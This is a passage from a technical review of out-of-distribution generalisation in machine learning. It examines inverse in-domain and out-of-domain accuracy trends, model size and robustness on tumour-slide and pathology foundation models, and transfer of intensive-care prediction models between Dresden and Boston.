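*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) argues that choices like this led earlier studies to miss cases where higher home accuracy goes with lower accuracy elsewhere. Early in training, a model may learn features that work everywhere, which raises both scores. Later it may learn features that work only at home, so its home score rises slowly while the other falls. Anyone who tests only the finished models, or only those with the best home scores, misses this second stage.

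They tested this on tumour slides with ten copies of a 121-layer network, each pretrained from different random starting values. They froze all but the last layer of each copy and retrained that layer for one to ten passes through the data, using ten random seeds for each length, which produced 1,000 classifiers. Among classifiers built on the same copy, more passes usually meant slightly higher home accuracy and lower accuracy at the new hospital.

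The differences in home accuracy were small, so Teney and colleagues also trained classifiers in sets of 24, with a penalty that pushed those in each set to rely on different features. These classifiers covered a much wider range of scores. As home accuracy rose, accuracy at the new hospital first rose and then fell.

Next, they discarded most of their data to show how a study could miss the pattern. They kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten copies of the network together. The points formed a vertical band, with nearly equal home scores, widely varying scores at the new hospital and no visible inverse trend. The copies' overall scores at the new hospital differed so much that pooling them hid the trend within each copy.

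Testing many architectures doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because different designs trained in the same way often learn similar things. Teney and colleagues found inverse trends of varying strength on four of five further datasets, including Waterbirds, using standard networks and well-known training methods. They also prove, for linear models, that adding a feature whose relation to the outcome changes enough between sources lowers the error in the training population and raises it in the new one.

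Wenzel and colleagues (2022) saw no inverse trends in a large study of fine-tuned networks, and thought that reducing a model's capacity was a poor way to improve its performance on new data. Teney and colleagues reply that this advice assumes the positive trend continues. That is a fair criticism of the reasoning, but the tumour-slide experiment doesn't show that a smaller model would have done better, because all 1,000 ordinary classifiers were the same size. They differed in how long they trained and from what starting point.

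### Searching for the images on which the trend reverses

An inverse trend can also hide inside a plot with a clear positive line, because each point is an average over thousands of pictures. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, built a method called OODSelect to look for it. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which pictures from the new source each model classified correctly. The method then gives every new picture a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimise

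correlation(home accuracy, weighted accuracy on new pictures) + λ(S − sum of weights)²

where S is the size of subset the researchers want and λ sets how strictly the method keeps to it. Most weights end up close to 0 or 1, and the pictures with weights near 1 form the subset. The home accuracies and the set of models stay fixed, so only the choice of pictures can change the correlation.

In Terra Incognita, a collection of wildlife photographs, the models were trained on pictures from three camera locations and tested on 6,122 pictures from a fourth. The correlation between the models' accuracy at the training locations and at the new one was 0.89 on all 6,122 pictures, but −0.77 on a selected subset of 1,000 (16%). Many of the selected pictures showed animals that were partly hidden or photographed in infrared at night, while the rejected ones looked more like the training pictures, with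 the animal centred and in daylight.

The two medical tasks had larger subsets. For chest radiographs, 1,800 models were trained on four public collections to tell whether an image showed any abnormality, then tested on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a single institution. For tumour slides, 944 models were tested on images from two hospitals not included in training. For each dataset, the table gives the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower, the cut-off that Salaudeen and colleagues use for a reversal. It also gives the rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models and is less sensitive to a few extreme ones.

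| New source | All pictures: correlation | All pictures: rank correlation | Reversed subset | Subset: correlation | Subset: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest radiographs | 0.85 | 0.84 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| Online comments (toxic or not) | 0.98 | 0.90 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
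| Wildlife (Terra Incognita) | 0.89 | 0.60 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Everyday photographs (VLCS) | 0.95 | 0.61 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Sketches (PACS) | 0.81 | 0.67 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | +0.35 |

Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that outlying models don't drive their results. The chest radiograph results support this conclusion, since both measures reverse at nearly every subset size. For hospital 5 and the sketches, however, the rank correlation on the subset is positive, so the reversal there depends on how far apart a minority of models are. The headline wildlife result is also weaker by rank correlation, which is only −0.22 on the subset of 1,000 pictures, with a standard error of 0.18.

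*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". Those percentages match the sizes of the subsets at the −0.3 cut-off. With a correlation that weak, models with higher home accuracy tend to do somewhat worse, but the best one need not rank near last. On 30,000 of the radiographs (42%), however, both correlations were −0.99, so the order of the models was almost completely reversed.

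### Could the reversals be due to chance?

A search for pictures that good models get wrong will always find some. Suppose two models classify 1,000 new pictures. Both are right on 600 and both are wrong on 200. The stronger model alone is right on 110, and the weaker model alone is right on 90, so the stronger one wins by 710 to 690. Remove the 110 pictures that only the stronger model got right, and the weaker model wins by 690 to 600 on the remaining 890. This works for any two models that disagree, even if they disagree only by chance. The size of a reversed subset is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the stronger model generalises worse.

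Finding one subset that reverses the order of all the models is harder when there are many of them, but for the radiographs, OODSelect could choose from 71,433 images to fit about 1,080 models. The most important control is therefore a split of the models. Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models to choose the images and 20% to choose the method's settings, then calculated the correlations on the remaining 20%. These held-out models also showed the reversal on the chosen images. If the method had only exploited chance disagreements, they should have shown roughly the usual positive trend.

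Those held-out models still came from the same families as models used in the search. A 50-layer and a 152-layer ResNet, for example, may make the same mistakes because they share a design. In a further test, the researchers kept each family on one side of the split. The reversal for chest radiographs became weaker but remained, so the pattern carries over to other designs trained on the same images. Because all the models were trained on those images, the test can't show whether models trained at another hospital would fail on the same patients.

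Random subsets kept the positive trend at all but the smallest sizes, so using fewer pictures doesn't cause a reversal. Another comparison used the pictures that the most models got wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues describe the correlations on these pictures as near zero and infer that their method finds more than hard or badly labelled cases. Their description mostly holds, but the correlation was −0.44 on the hardest 7,500 radiographs, so difficulty may account for part of the effect.

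Differences in decision thresholds could also produce a reversal. In a two-class task, this could happen if the method selects mostly images from one class and the models that do better on in-distribution data are also more likely to call a case abnormal. This seems unlikely for the radiographs, because 39% of the selected images had no abnormality, compared with 38% of the full set.

Labelling differences are harder to rule out as a cause. If the selected radiographs had wrong labels, better models would score worse on them. Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models that had not been trained on the task, and for these the correlation on the selected radiographs was 0.94. That makes random labelling errors a poor explanation, although the researchers warn that these models may have already seen the public datasets. But the radiograph collections had different annotation guidelines.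 A model that had learned the guidelines used for its training data well would disagree more often with labels made under other rules, even if it used no shortcut. The controls show that the reversal is systematic, but they give less support to the paper's claim that spurious correlations cause it.

The affected patients are also hard to identify. A category of pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, made up 68% of the selected radiographs and 61% of the full set. The mix of sex and race also differed. Salaudeen and colleagues say that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions, but a modest excess of these patients in the subset doesn't establish that the trend reverses among all of them. Testing that requires defining the group before looking at the models' errors. The study held out models but not patients, so it offers no tested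 rule for telling whether a new patient belongs to the subset.

### Larger and more accurate are different things

The reversals concern models with higher home accuracy, which aren't necessarily larger. Among the networks that Naganuma and colleagues used, VGG19 has 144 million parameters and 72.4% accuracy on ImageNet, while the smallest standard EfficientNet has 5 million parameters and 76.5% accuracy. Salaudeen and colleagues mixed old and new designs, pretrained and untrained starting points, and many training settings. They didn't sort their results by size, so a model at the low end of their plots could be a small network or a large one that trained badly.

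To isolate the effect of size, one can check whether larger models do better or worse on the new source than their home accuracy predicts. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) uses this kind of adjustment for a different purpose. It takes language models' scores on several new test sets, subtracts the scores predicted from their home results, and studies the difference.

An appendix by Naganuma and colleagues allows a rough version of this for image networks. It compares networks of different sizes within three families, using the same learning rate throughout and averaging three runs. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the smaller network to the larger one, first on in-distribution data and then on the unseen source.

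| Family and parameters | PACS | OfficeHome | DomainNet | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 26 to 60 million | 0.0 / +6.4 | +1.0 / +4.9 | +3.3 / +2.9 | −0.7 / −0.2 |
| ConvNeXt, 50 to 89 million | +0.1 / +0.9 | +0.2 / +1.1 | +0.7 / +1.1 | −0.3 / −1.7 |
| Vision transformer, 22 to 87 million | +1.0 / +2.1 | +0.7 / +6.0 | +3.8 / +5.1 | −0.9 / 0.0 |

None of the 12 comparisons is a rank reversal. On PACS, the larger ResNet was no better on data from the training sources but gained 6.4 points on the unseen source, so testing only on the training sources would have missed the benefit of size. On VLCS, which combines four collections of ordinary photographs, size didn't help. The larger ConvNeXt lost 1.7 points on the unseen source, well beyond the variation between runs, but it also lost a little on the training sources.

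These scores are averages over whole test sets, like those that hid the reversals in the radiographs. A larger ResNet could gain 6.4 points overall and still do worse on a consistent subset of images. Testing for this would require running the subset search on models from one family, ordered by parameter count instead of home accuracy, which neither study did.

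## Tumour slides: hospitals the model has not seen

Pathologists look for cancer by staining a thin slice of tissue with dyes and examining it under a microscope. Many laboratories now scan these slides, so a model can examine them too. The colours in a scan depend on the dyes and the scanner as well as the tissue, so similar tumours from two hospitals can look quite different. Teney and colleagues found their inverse trends in slides like these, but all their models were the same size. Other researchers have compared models of different sizes.

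### Camelyon17

The usual test collection is Camelyon17, which has lymph-node slides from breast cancer patients at five Dutch hospitals. The version in *WILDS* consists of about 450,000 small patches from 50 slides, ten per hospital. A model has to decide whether the centre of each patch contains any tumour, which is true for half of the patches. Three hospitals supply the training patches, and developers use patches from a fourth to choose settings. *WILDS* uses the fifth hospital for testing because its patches looked the most distinctive.

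They trained a 121-layer network ten times from different random starting values.

| Source of the test patches | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| The three training hospitals | 93.2% | 5.2 points |
| Fourth hospital | 84.9% | 3.1 points |
| Fifth hospital | 70.3% | 6.4 points |

The in-distribution test is unusually easy, because its patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches. Some of the drop in accuracy could therefore come from testing on new slides rather than on a new hospital. To check this, the researchers moved one of the fifth hospital's slides into the training set. Accuracy on the hospital's other nine slides rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, although none of them were used for training. Much of the drop therefore came from the unfamiliar appearance of that hospital's slides, not from the nine slides being too hard to classify.

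### A small generative classifier against a large one

An ordinary classifier estimates p(y|x), the probability of a label y given a picture x. A generative classifier instead estimates p(x|y), how probable the picture would be if the label were y, and then applies Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) × p(y) / p(x)

The term p(x) is the same for both labels. So is p(y) here, because half the patches contain tumour. The classifier therefore chooses the label that makes the picture more probable.

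Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, used diffusion models, which learn to generate pictures by removing noise from them. To classify a patch, they added random noise to it and had the network predict that noise, once with the label "tumour" and once with "normal". They did this with 100 samples of noise and chose the label with the lower average error. For example, a patch with an average error of 0.120 for "tumour" and 0.123 for "normal" would be classified as tumour.

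The researchers expected generative classifiers to rely less on shortcuts. Once an ordinary classifier can use a shortcut to get most training cases right, it learns little more from those cases. A generative classifier has to model the whole image, including the cells. On Camelyon17, the generative classifier reached 98.3% on in-distribution patches and 90.8% at the unseen hospital, while an ordinary classifier reached 95.2% and 78.3%.

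Li and colleagues then varied the size of the generative classifier. On satellite pictures and online comments, larger models did better both in-distribution and out-of-distribution. On Camelyon17, a smaller model did clearly better at the unseen hospital than one 5.5 times as large. In their discussion, they don't say which of the two did better on patches from the training hospitals, so extra size hurt here, but we can't tell whether the models' ranking reversed between the training hospitals and the unseen one.

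They suggest that the larger model overfitted to the limited training data. This is plausible, because the 302,436 training patches come from only 30 slides. They also saw classification accuracy fall on Waterbirds as a diffusion model began to overfit. A home test on Camelyon17 could fail to reveal this overfitting, because it uses the same 30 slides, and a model that had memorised their appearance could still score well.

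The result is still weak evidence about size in general. It comes from one hospital, chosen because its slides looked unusual, and accuracy there varied widely between runs of the *WILDS* network. Li and colleagues also used default settings for their diffusion models, and these may have suited one model size better than the other.

Li and colleagues compared ordinary classifiers using ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers, trying four learning rates and four strengths of weight decay. Extra size had no effect on Camelyon17. On the satellite images, 101 layers did better than 50, but 152 did no better than 101. Li and colleagues' conclusion that ordinary classifiers make poor use of extra capacity is stronger than this evidence supports, because the largest network has little more than twice the parameters of the smallest and all of them started from random weights. Pham and colleagues also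 found that size made little difference to networks trained from scratch, whereas the larger pretrained networks in Naganuma and colleagues' study usually did better on unseen sources.

Kasa, Raavi and colleagues argue in *Generative vs Discriminative?* that evidence that generative classifiers avoid shortcuts often fails to separate the type of classifier from its architecture. This objection is fair for the Camelyon17 scores, since the standard diffusion network has 395 million parameters and a different design from the ResNets. Li and colleagues did match design and size on the online comments, where the generative classifier had higher worst-group accuracy than the ordinary one (61.4% against 35.7%) but lower in-distribution accuracy (79.8% against 91.4%). The objection doesn't affect the size experiment, which compared generative classifiers with each other.

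### Pathology foundation models on TCGA and other collections

Most recent work on slides starts from a foundation model, a network pretrained on a large collection of mostly unlabelled slides. *Evaluating Vision and Pathology Foundation Models for Computational Pathology* (Gevaert, Bareja and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 pretrained models on 41 tasks. Nineteen used slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive of more than 10,000 patients, seven used another archive, CPTAC, and eight used other public benchmarks. For each task, the researchers froze the model and trained a linear probe, a linear classifier that takes the model's features as input.

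Among the pathology models that use only images, large vision transformers (roughly 300 million parameters or more) did significantly better on TCGA than small (21 million) and medium (85 million) ones. Performance did not differ significantly by size on CPTAC or the public benchmarks.

The larger models' gain didn't transfer to the other collections, but the ranking didn't reverse. The smaller models only stopped being distinguishably worse, and the four best models on the public benchmarks were all large. A real advantage would also be harder to detect with seven or eight tasks than with 19.

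Some individual models did rank differently on TCGA and the public benchmarks. H-optimus-0, with 1.1 billion parameters, beat the 307-million-parameter UNI on TCGA by 0.702 to 0.700, averaged over four accuracy measures. On the public benchmarks it lost by 0.766 to 0.784. But the 0.002 gap on TCGA is negligible, and scores varied far more than that from task to task.

The comparison also differs from ordinary external validation. Gevaert and colleagues trained a new linear probe on CPTAC slides before testing on CPTAC, so the result measures how useful the frozen features were for those slides, not how well a classifier already trained on TCGA would work on them.

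They warn that many of the models had probably seen TCGA slides in pretraining, which could inflate the TCGA scores. But their list of models shows that this would mostly have helped the smaller ones.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of vision transformers | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| With TCGA in their pretraining data | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Pretrained with DINOv2, a newer method | 0 | 1 | 8 |
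| Slides used in pretraining | 10,000 to 36,000 | 6,000 to 1 million | 58,000 to 3.1 million |

If familiarity with TCGA raises scores, the large models' lead on TCGA would have been even bigger without it, and their lead should have widened on other collections. The overlap therefore can't explain the result by itself.

The larger models also had a newer pretraining method and usually more data, and either could have produced their lead on TCGA. On every group of tasks, models pretrained on fewer than 100,000 slides did significantly worse than those pretrained on more, though going beyond a million brought no clear gain. Larger models may also be better at the kind of task in TCGA. Many TCGA tasks involve predicting a tumour's molecular subtype from a whole slide, while the public benchmarks involve classifying small patches. However, the CPTAC tasks also use whole slides, and larger models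 had no such advantage on them.

### How a slide shows which hospital it came from

Another possible explanation is that the TCGA slides contain traces of the hospitals that supplied them. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) studied these traces in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, and Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026) summarise that work and later studies in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*. Networks can identify which site submitted a slide, even after standard corrections for differences in stain colour. Patients also differ between sites, so identifying the site helps to predict a patient's characteristics. The traces come partly from biological differences between patients and partly from how the laboratories prepared and scanned the tissue.

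Foundation models pick up these traces without any site labels. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) uses a robustness index based on the 50 patches whose features are most similar to those of a given patch. An index above 1 means cancer type influences which patches are most similar more than medical centre does. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which summarises the study, a patch's features predicted its medical centre with 93% to 99% accuracy for nine of the ten models. When the models misclassified tissue, they tended to confuse it with other tissue from the same centre.

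The Camelyon slides show how much of this can come from the scanner. Three of the five hospitals used the same model of scanner, and the other two each used a different one. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) grouped patches by their features in the model Phikon-v2. Patches from the three hospitals with the same scanner formed one group, and patches from each of the other two formed their own. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the groups scored 0.46 against hospital labels and 0.00 against labels for whether the tissue contained tumour.

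They then fine-tuned ten models to make their features less sensitive to differences in staining and scanning. The fine-tuning data included none of the five Camelyon hospitals. After fine-tuning, Phikon-v2's groups scored 0.67 for matching tumour status and 0.01 for matching hospital. The table gives a newer robustness index, which has a maximum of 1, for the seven models whose approximate size is clear from the two papers.

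| Model | Parameters (millions) | TCGA index | Camelyon index | Camelyon index after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 85 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| AquaViT | 85 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Phikon-v2 | 307 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| UNI2 | 632 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Virchow2 | 632 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 1,100 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| H-optimus-0 | 1,100 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.93 |

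Size is a poor guide to robustness here. AquaViT is the same size as Phikon but has a far higher Camelyon index, and it also beats Prov-GigaPath, which is about 13 times as large. Fine-tuning raised Phikon-v2 from near the bottom to 0.70 without changing its size. In a separate comparison of 20 models, which *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* also summarises, robustness had a correlation of 0.69 with the amount of pretraining data. Averages like these can hide failures, and *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) finds that no model is robust in every setting.

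### What a slide shows about the patient

Models can also recover information about the patient from a slide. Chen and colleagues used 1.3 million slides from 257,322 patients of the Mount Sinai health system in New York. For each organ, they trained a classifier on features from a small vision transformer. The mean AUROC was 0.83 for sex (excluding organs such as the prostate and ovary), 0.73 for age group and 0.66 for self-reported race. The AUROC for sex ranged from 0.59 in the pancreas to 0.97 in the stomach.

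A model could get such results by recognising the diagnosis. For example, people aged 20 to 34 made up 30% of the breast cases in a group dominated by fibroadenoma, a benign lump, but 10% of all breast cases. The researchers grouped cases with similar diagnoses and measured AUROC within each group. It fell by only about 0.01 for sex and race and 0.02 for age, so diagnosis accounted for little of the model's performance.

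In another of their experiments, training the classifier on groups of cases with similar diagnoses lowered AUROC for sex from 0.822 to 0.697. Nearly all of this drop came from training in groups, because AUROC still fell to 0.702 when they grouped cases at random. Matching the groups by diagnosis lowered it by only another 0.005.

The health system stains and scans its slides centrally, so differences between laboratories are a less likely explanation for the signal than they would be in TCGA. The signal could come from the tissue itself, such as pigment in the skin, or from which patients doctors choose to biopsy. Chen and colleagues didn't hold out a hospital, so they couldn't test whether the signal carries over to a new one, as tissue differences might and biopsy habits might not. They also caution that even if a model can predict a patient's sex or race, a cancer classifier doesn't necessarily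 use that information.

### Splitting the data by hospital

A random split puts slides from every hospital in both the training and test sets, so a model can raise its test score by recognising the hospital. Suppose hospitals A and B supply equal numbers of tumours, and a certain mutation is present in 70% of A's and 30% of B's. A model that scores slides only by hospital, with A above B, has an AUROC of 0.70 on a random split. At a new hospital C, it gives every slide the same score, so its AUROC is 0.50.

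Suppose a small model uses only the tissue, with an AUROC of 0.75 at any hospital, and a large model uses the tissue equally well but also recognises the hospital. If tissue scores are normally distributed and the large model combines the two kinds of evidence optimally for A and B, the results are as follows.

| Model | Random split of A and B | New hospital C |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises only the hospital | 0.70 | 0.50 |
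| Small, reads only the tissue | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Large, reads both | 0.82 | 0.75 |

At hospital C, the large model loses its lead but doesn't fall behind, because it adds the same amount to every score. It could fall behind if C had two scanners that each handled half the tumours. If one made slides that look like A's from tumours with a 30% mutation rate, and the other made slides that look like B's from tumours with a 70% rate, the large model's AUROC would be 0.54.

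The pattern in Gevaert and colleagues' results would fit this example if larger models made more use of hospital traces. Their description of the TCGA split doesn't mention keeping hospitals apart. But the robustness scores give this explanation little support, since most of the larger models had a higher TCGA index than Phikon. The scores don't rule it out either, because the index measures whether tissue or hospital has more influence on similarity, and a linear probe can still use hospital information when tissue has more influence. Repeating the TCGA tasks with whole hospitals held out would test the explanation directly.

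In the original Camelyon17 competition, the training and test sets both contained slides from all five hospitals, so the results couldn't have shown the drop to 70.3% accuracy that *WILDS* found at the fifth hospital when it was held out. Holding out one hospital may not be enough either, since the same networks averaged 84.9% at the fourth. Runs with similar accuracy at the fourth hospital also varied widely at the fifth, so accuracy at one new hospital didn't reliably predict accuracy at another.

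The difficulty of the test also depends on which hospital is held out. If that hospital has the same scanner as a training hospital, a model that relies on traces of the scanner may still do well. Three of the Camelyon hospitals share a scanner, so holding out one of them while training on the other two would be a much easier test than holding out a hospital with its own scanner.

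## Intensive care records: models moved between Dresden and Boston

Intensive care units everywhere record heart rate, blood pressure and much the same blood tests, so a model built on one hospital's records can run on another's. In *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) compared how well simple and complex models maintain their performance when moved to another hospital.

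### Two hospitals and six models

The Dresden data cover 25,062 patients in the university hospital's surgical and anaesthetic units between 2004 and 2023. The Boston data are 94,458 records from MIMIC-IV, a public database of five intensive care units at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The researchers chose 28 features that both hospitals record, mostly vital signs and laboratory values. They left out drugs, treatments and reasons for admission, which vary more between hospitals. They averaged each measurement over 24 hours and estimated missing values from similar patients.

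The models predicted death in the unit, a stay of at least seven days, and readmission within 72 hours of discharge. Bohlen and colleagues sorted them into three levels of complexity:

- *Low*: logistic regression, which computes risk from a weighted sum of the features, and a single decision tree.
- *Medium*: two generalised additive models, which replace each weight with a curve. The score is b + f₁(x₁) + … + f₂₈(x₂₈), where each f can bend but depends on only one feature. The more successful of the two was the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM).
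- *High*: gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, and a neural network. In both, the effect of one feature can depend on the others.

They trained every model at each hospital, tested it at both and used two measures of loss:

model-specific loss = AUROC at the new hospital − AUROC at home

comparative loss = AUROC at the new hospital − highest AUROC there among the six transferred models

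The first is the generalisation gap with its sign reversed, and the second compares the models on the same new patients.

### The ranking at home and after transfer

Bohlen and colleagues multiply AUROC by 100, so one point in this table is 0.01 on the usual scale. The last two columns give the smallest and largest drops between hospitals.

| Outcome | Trained in | Best at home | Best after transfer | Smallest drop | Largest drop |
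|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Dresden | Boosted trees, 89.73 | EBM | 6.45 (logistic regression) | 11.5 (neural network) |
| Death | Boston | Boosted trees, 88.53 | EBM | 6.14 (logistic regression) | 10.15 (neural network) |
| Long stay | Dresden | EBM, 73.72 | Logistic regression | 0.8 (logistic regression) | 8.93 (neural network) |
| Long stay | Boston | Boosted trees, 78.39 | Logistic regression | 15.03 (logistic regression) | 20.1 (boosted trees) |
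| Readmission | Dresden | EBM, 64.20 | EBM or logistic regression | 1.15 (decision tree) | 9.56 (neural network) |
| Readmission | Boston | Boosted trees, 64.59 | EBM or logistic regression | 4.26 (logistic regression) | 9.17 (boosted trees) |

For readmission, the EBM came first in one direction and logistic regression in the other.

For mortality, boosted trees and the EBM reversed order in both directions of transfer. When tested at the hospital where they were trained, boosted trees beat the EBM by 89.73 to 89.27 in Dresden and by 88.53 to 87.62 in Boston. After transfer, the EBM had the highest score of all six models at both hospitals. Across all six rows, boosted trees had the best score at the training hospital in four but never came first after transfer. The single decision tree never came first either, so simplicity alone was not enough to make a model transfer best.

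Predictions of long stays transferred worst. Boosted trees trained in Boston fell to about 58 in Dresden, not far above chance. Long stays are also harder to predict in Dresden, where the best locally trained model reached only 73.7. About 15 of the 20 points lost therefore reflect poor transfer, and the rest reflects the harder task. Logistic regression trained in Dresden lost only 0.8 points in Boston, but it started below 73.7, so it still finished at least five points behind the best model trained in Boston. Bohlen and colleagues suggest that length of stay depends on hospital policy and clinicians' judgement, whereas death mainly reflects physiology.

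### When outside data stops helping

A hospital with some records of its own can train a model on those alone or add another hospital's. *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients* (2018) hypothesised that a local model would at first perform worse than a transferred one, then overtake it once there were enough local patients. Bohlen and colleagues looked for a crossover between training on local records alone and adding outside data. They trained models on between 250 and 16,000 Dresden patients, with and without 55,832 Boston records.

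For mortality, adding the Boston records helped only up to about 500 Dresden patients for logistic regression, 1,250 for the EBM and 4,250 for boosted trees. With more Dresden patients than that, the models did better without the Boston records. Results were similar for the other two outcomes.

So a hospital with 3,000 patients of its own should add the Boston data if it uses boosted trees and leave them out if it uses logistic regression. Boosted trees transferred worse, but they kept benefiting from outside data at larger local sample sizes because they need more examples. The point at which outside data stop helping depends on how the hospital combines the data. With 500 Dresden patients, there are 112 Boston records for each local one, and giving local patients more weight might keep the Boston data useful at larger local sample sizes.

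Another option is to pretrain a model elsewhere and fine-tune it locally. In *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025), a model pretrained on MIMIC-IV and eICU, which covers many US hospitals, beat models trained from scratch on up to 10,000 MIMIC-III samples. But this is a weak test of transfer to a new hospital, because MIMIC-III is an older database from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-IV and overlaps with it.

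### Comparing what the models learned

To find out why transfer failed, Bohlen and colleagues compared the effect of each feature in models trained at the two hospitals. They read these effects directly from the logistic regression weights and the EBM curves. For boosted trees, they used SHAP values, which divide each prediction into approximate contributions from the features.

| Feature | Mortality models trained in Boston | Mortality models trained in Dresden |
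|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | Lowest risk at 70 to 80 beats a minute | Same |
| Carbon dioxide in the blood | Lowest risk around 40 mmHg | Same |
| Coma score | Lower score, higher risk | Same direction, weaker effect |
| Inspired oxygen | Lower concentration, higher risk | Lower concentration, lower risk |
| Albumin, a blood protein | Higher level, lower risk | Higher level, higher risk |

The inspired-oxygen column probably means different things at the two hospitals. Dresden appears to enter 21%, the concentration in room air, for patients who are not on a ventilator. Its values average 31%, and almost none are missing. Boston's average 55%, and 46% of patients have no value.

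The problem with albumin is harder to spot because its average is similar at both hospitals. The Boston relation agrees with the medical literature, and Bohlen and colleagues suspect a confounding factor in the Dresden data. They had found that the two hospitals' feature ranges overlapped by more than 90% and took this as a promising sign for transfer, but comparing ranges can't detect a relation that changes direction.

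Bohlen and colleagues conclude that the complex models lose more performance because they also use subtle patterns specific to one dataset, which plots of single features don't reveal. They argue that the two features above don't explain the extra loss, because logistic regression, the EBM and boosted trees all learned the same directions from the same hospital's data. Any of these models trained in Boston has the albumin relation backwards for Dresden, so albumin should hurt them all.

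That conclusion is plausible, but two models can learn the same direction for a feature and still differ in how heavily they rely on it. The one that relies on it more will lose more performance when the direction reverses. Retraining all six models without inspired oxygen and albumin would be a more direct test. If boosted trees still lost more, something other than these two features would have to be the cause.

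Recording habits may be one source of the subtler patterns. Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, trained models on 7,762 Boston patients and tested them on later patients there and on patients from 204 other US hospitals. Pike started with each patient's latest measurements as inputs, then added summaries of how the measurements changed over 48 hours, and finally added features describing when and how often staff took them.

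| Inputs | AUROC, later Boston patients | AUROC, 204 other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Latest values | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| Plus changes over time | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| Plus timing and frequency of measurement | 0.876 | 0.818 |

Changes in patients' measurements were useful everywhere, but the timing features gave no clear benefit outside Boston. When Pike trained models on the many-hospital data instead, timing features helped both at hospitals left out of training and in Boston. They still helped with the training set cut to 7,762 patients, which suggests that variety among hospitals mattered more than the number of patients.

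Bohlen and colleagues' models received averages rather than timings, but the values estimated for missing tests may carry similar information. Lactate was missing for 40% of Boston patients and almost no Dresden patients, so a flexible model trained in Boston might learn to recognise an estimated value and treat it as a sign that clinicians were not worried enough to order the test.

Pike's results also count against a general preference for simple models. Adding nearly 300 features that describe changes over time improved transfer for boosted trees and random forests, while logistic regression got worse as the inputs became richer.

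### What the Dresden and Boston result says about size

Bohlen and colleagues' study ranks complexity by type of model rather than number of parameters, and the two rankings can differ. For example, an additive model with 28 curves of 100 steps each has 2,800 adjustable values, while a network with one hidden layer of 50 units has about 1,500. The high-complexity models differ from the others in that their features can interact. Boosted trees can learn that low albumin is dangerous mainly in older patients, whereas a purely additive model has to add the same amount to the risk score for low albumin at every age. The study is therefore better evidence that learned interactions transfer poorly than that large models do. A test of size would vary the number of trees, or the width of the network, within one type of model.

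The statistical tests also make the result look more certain than it is. For each model, Bohlen and colleagues drew five overlapping training sets from one hospital and five overlapping test sets from the other, which gave 25 scores. If each training set leaves out a different fifth of the patients, any two share three quarters of their patients. *Time for a change* (2016) explains that such overlap makes an ordinary t-test on cross-validation scores produce far more false positives than its nominal rate. For 25 scores from repeated five-fold cross-validation, a standard correction described in *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) would make the standard error about 2.7 times as large.

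Bohlen and colleagues used a test based on ranks, but it too assumes independent comparisons. With six models and N independent comparisons, two average ranks differ significantly if the difference exceeds

2.85 × √(7/N)

For long stays, logistic regression had an average rank of 1.3 after transfer and boosted trees had 4.3, a difference of 3.0. The threshold for significance is 1.5 if all 25 scores are independent and 3.4 if there are effectively five. If only the two directions of transfer count as independent, the threshold is 5.3, which no result from two hospitals could reach because ranks from 1 to 6 can differ by at most 5. The EBM came first for mortality in every comparison, so the reversal between Dresden and Boston doesn't depend on one lucky sample of patients. These comparisons can't establish whether it would happen between two other hospitals.

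### Eleven databases, and a Korean counterexample

John, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested transfer across far more populations in *Comparison of deep learning and conventional methods for disease onset prediction*. They built models on six databases of health records or insurance claims and tested them on eleven, from North America, Europe and Asia. The models predicted dementia, lung cancer and bipolar disorder from age, sex and the previous year's diagnoses and prescriptions. The study compared two conventional methods (logistic regression and boosted trees) with two deep networks (a ResNet adapted for tables and a transformer).

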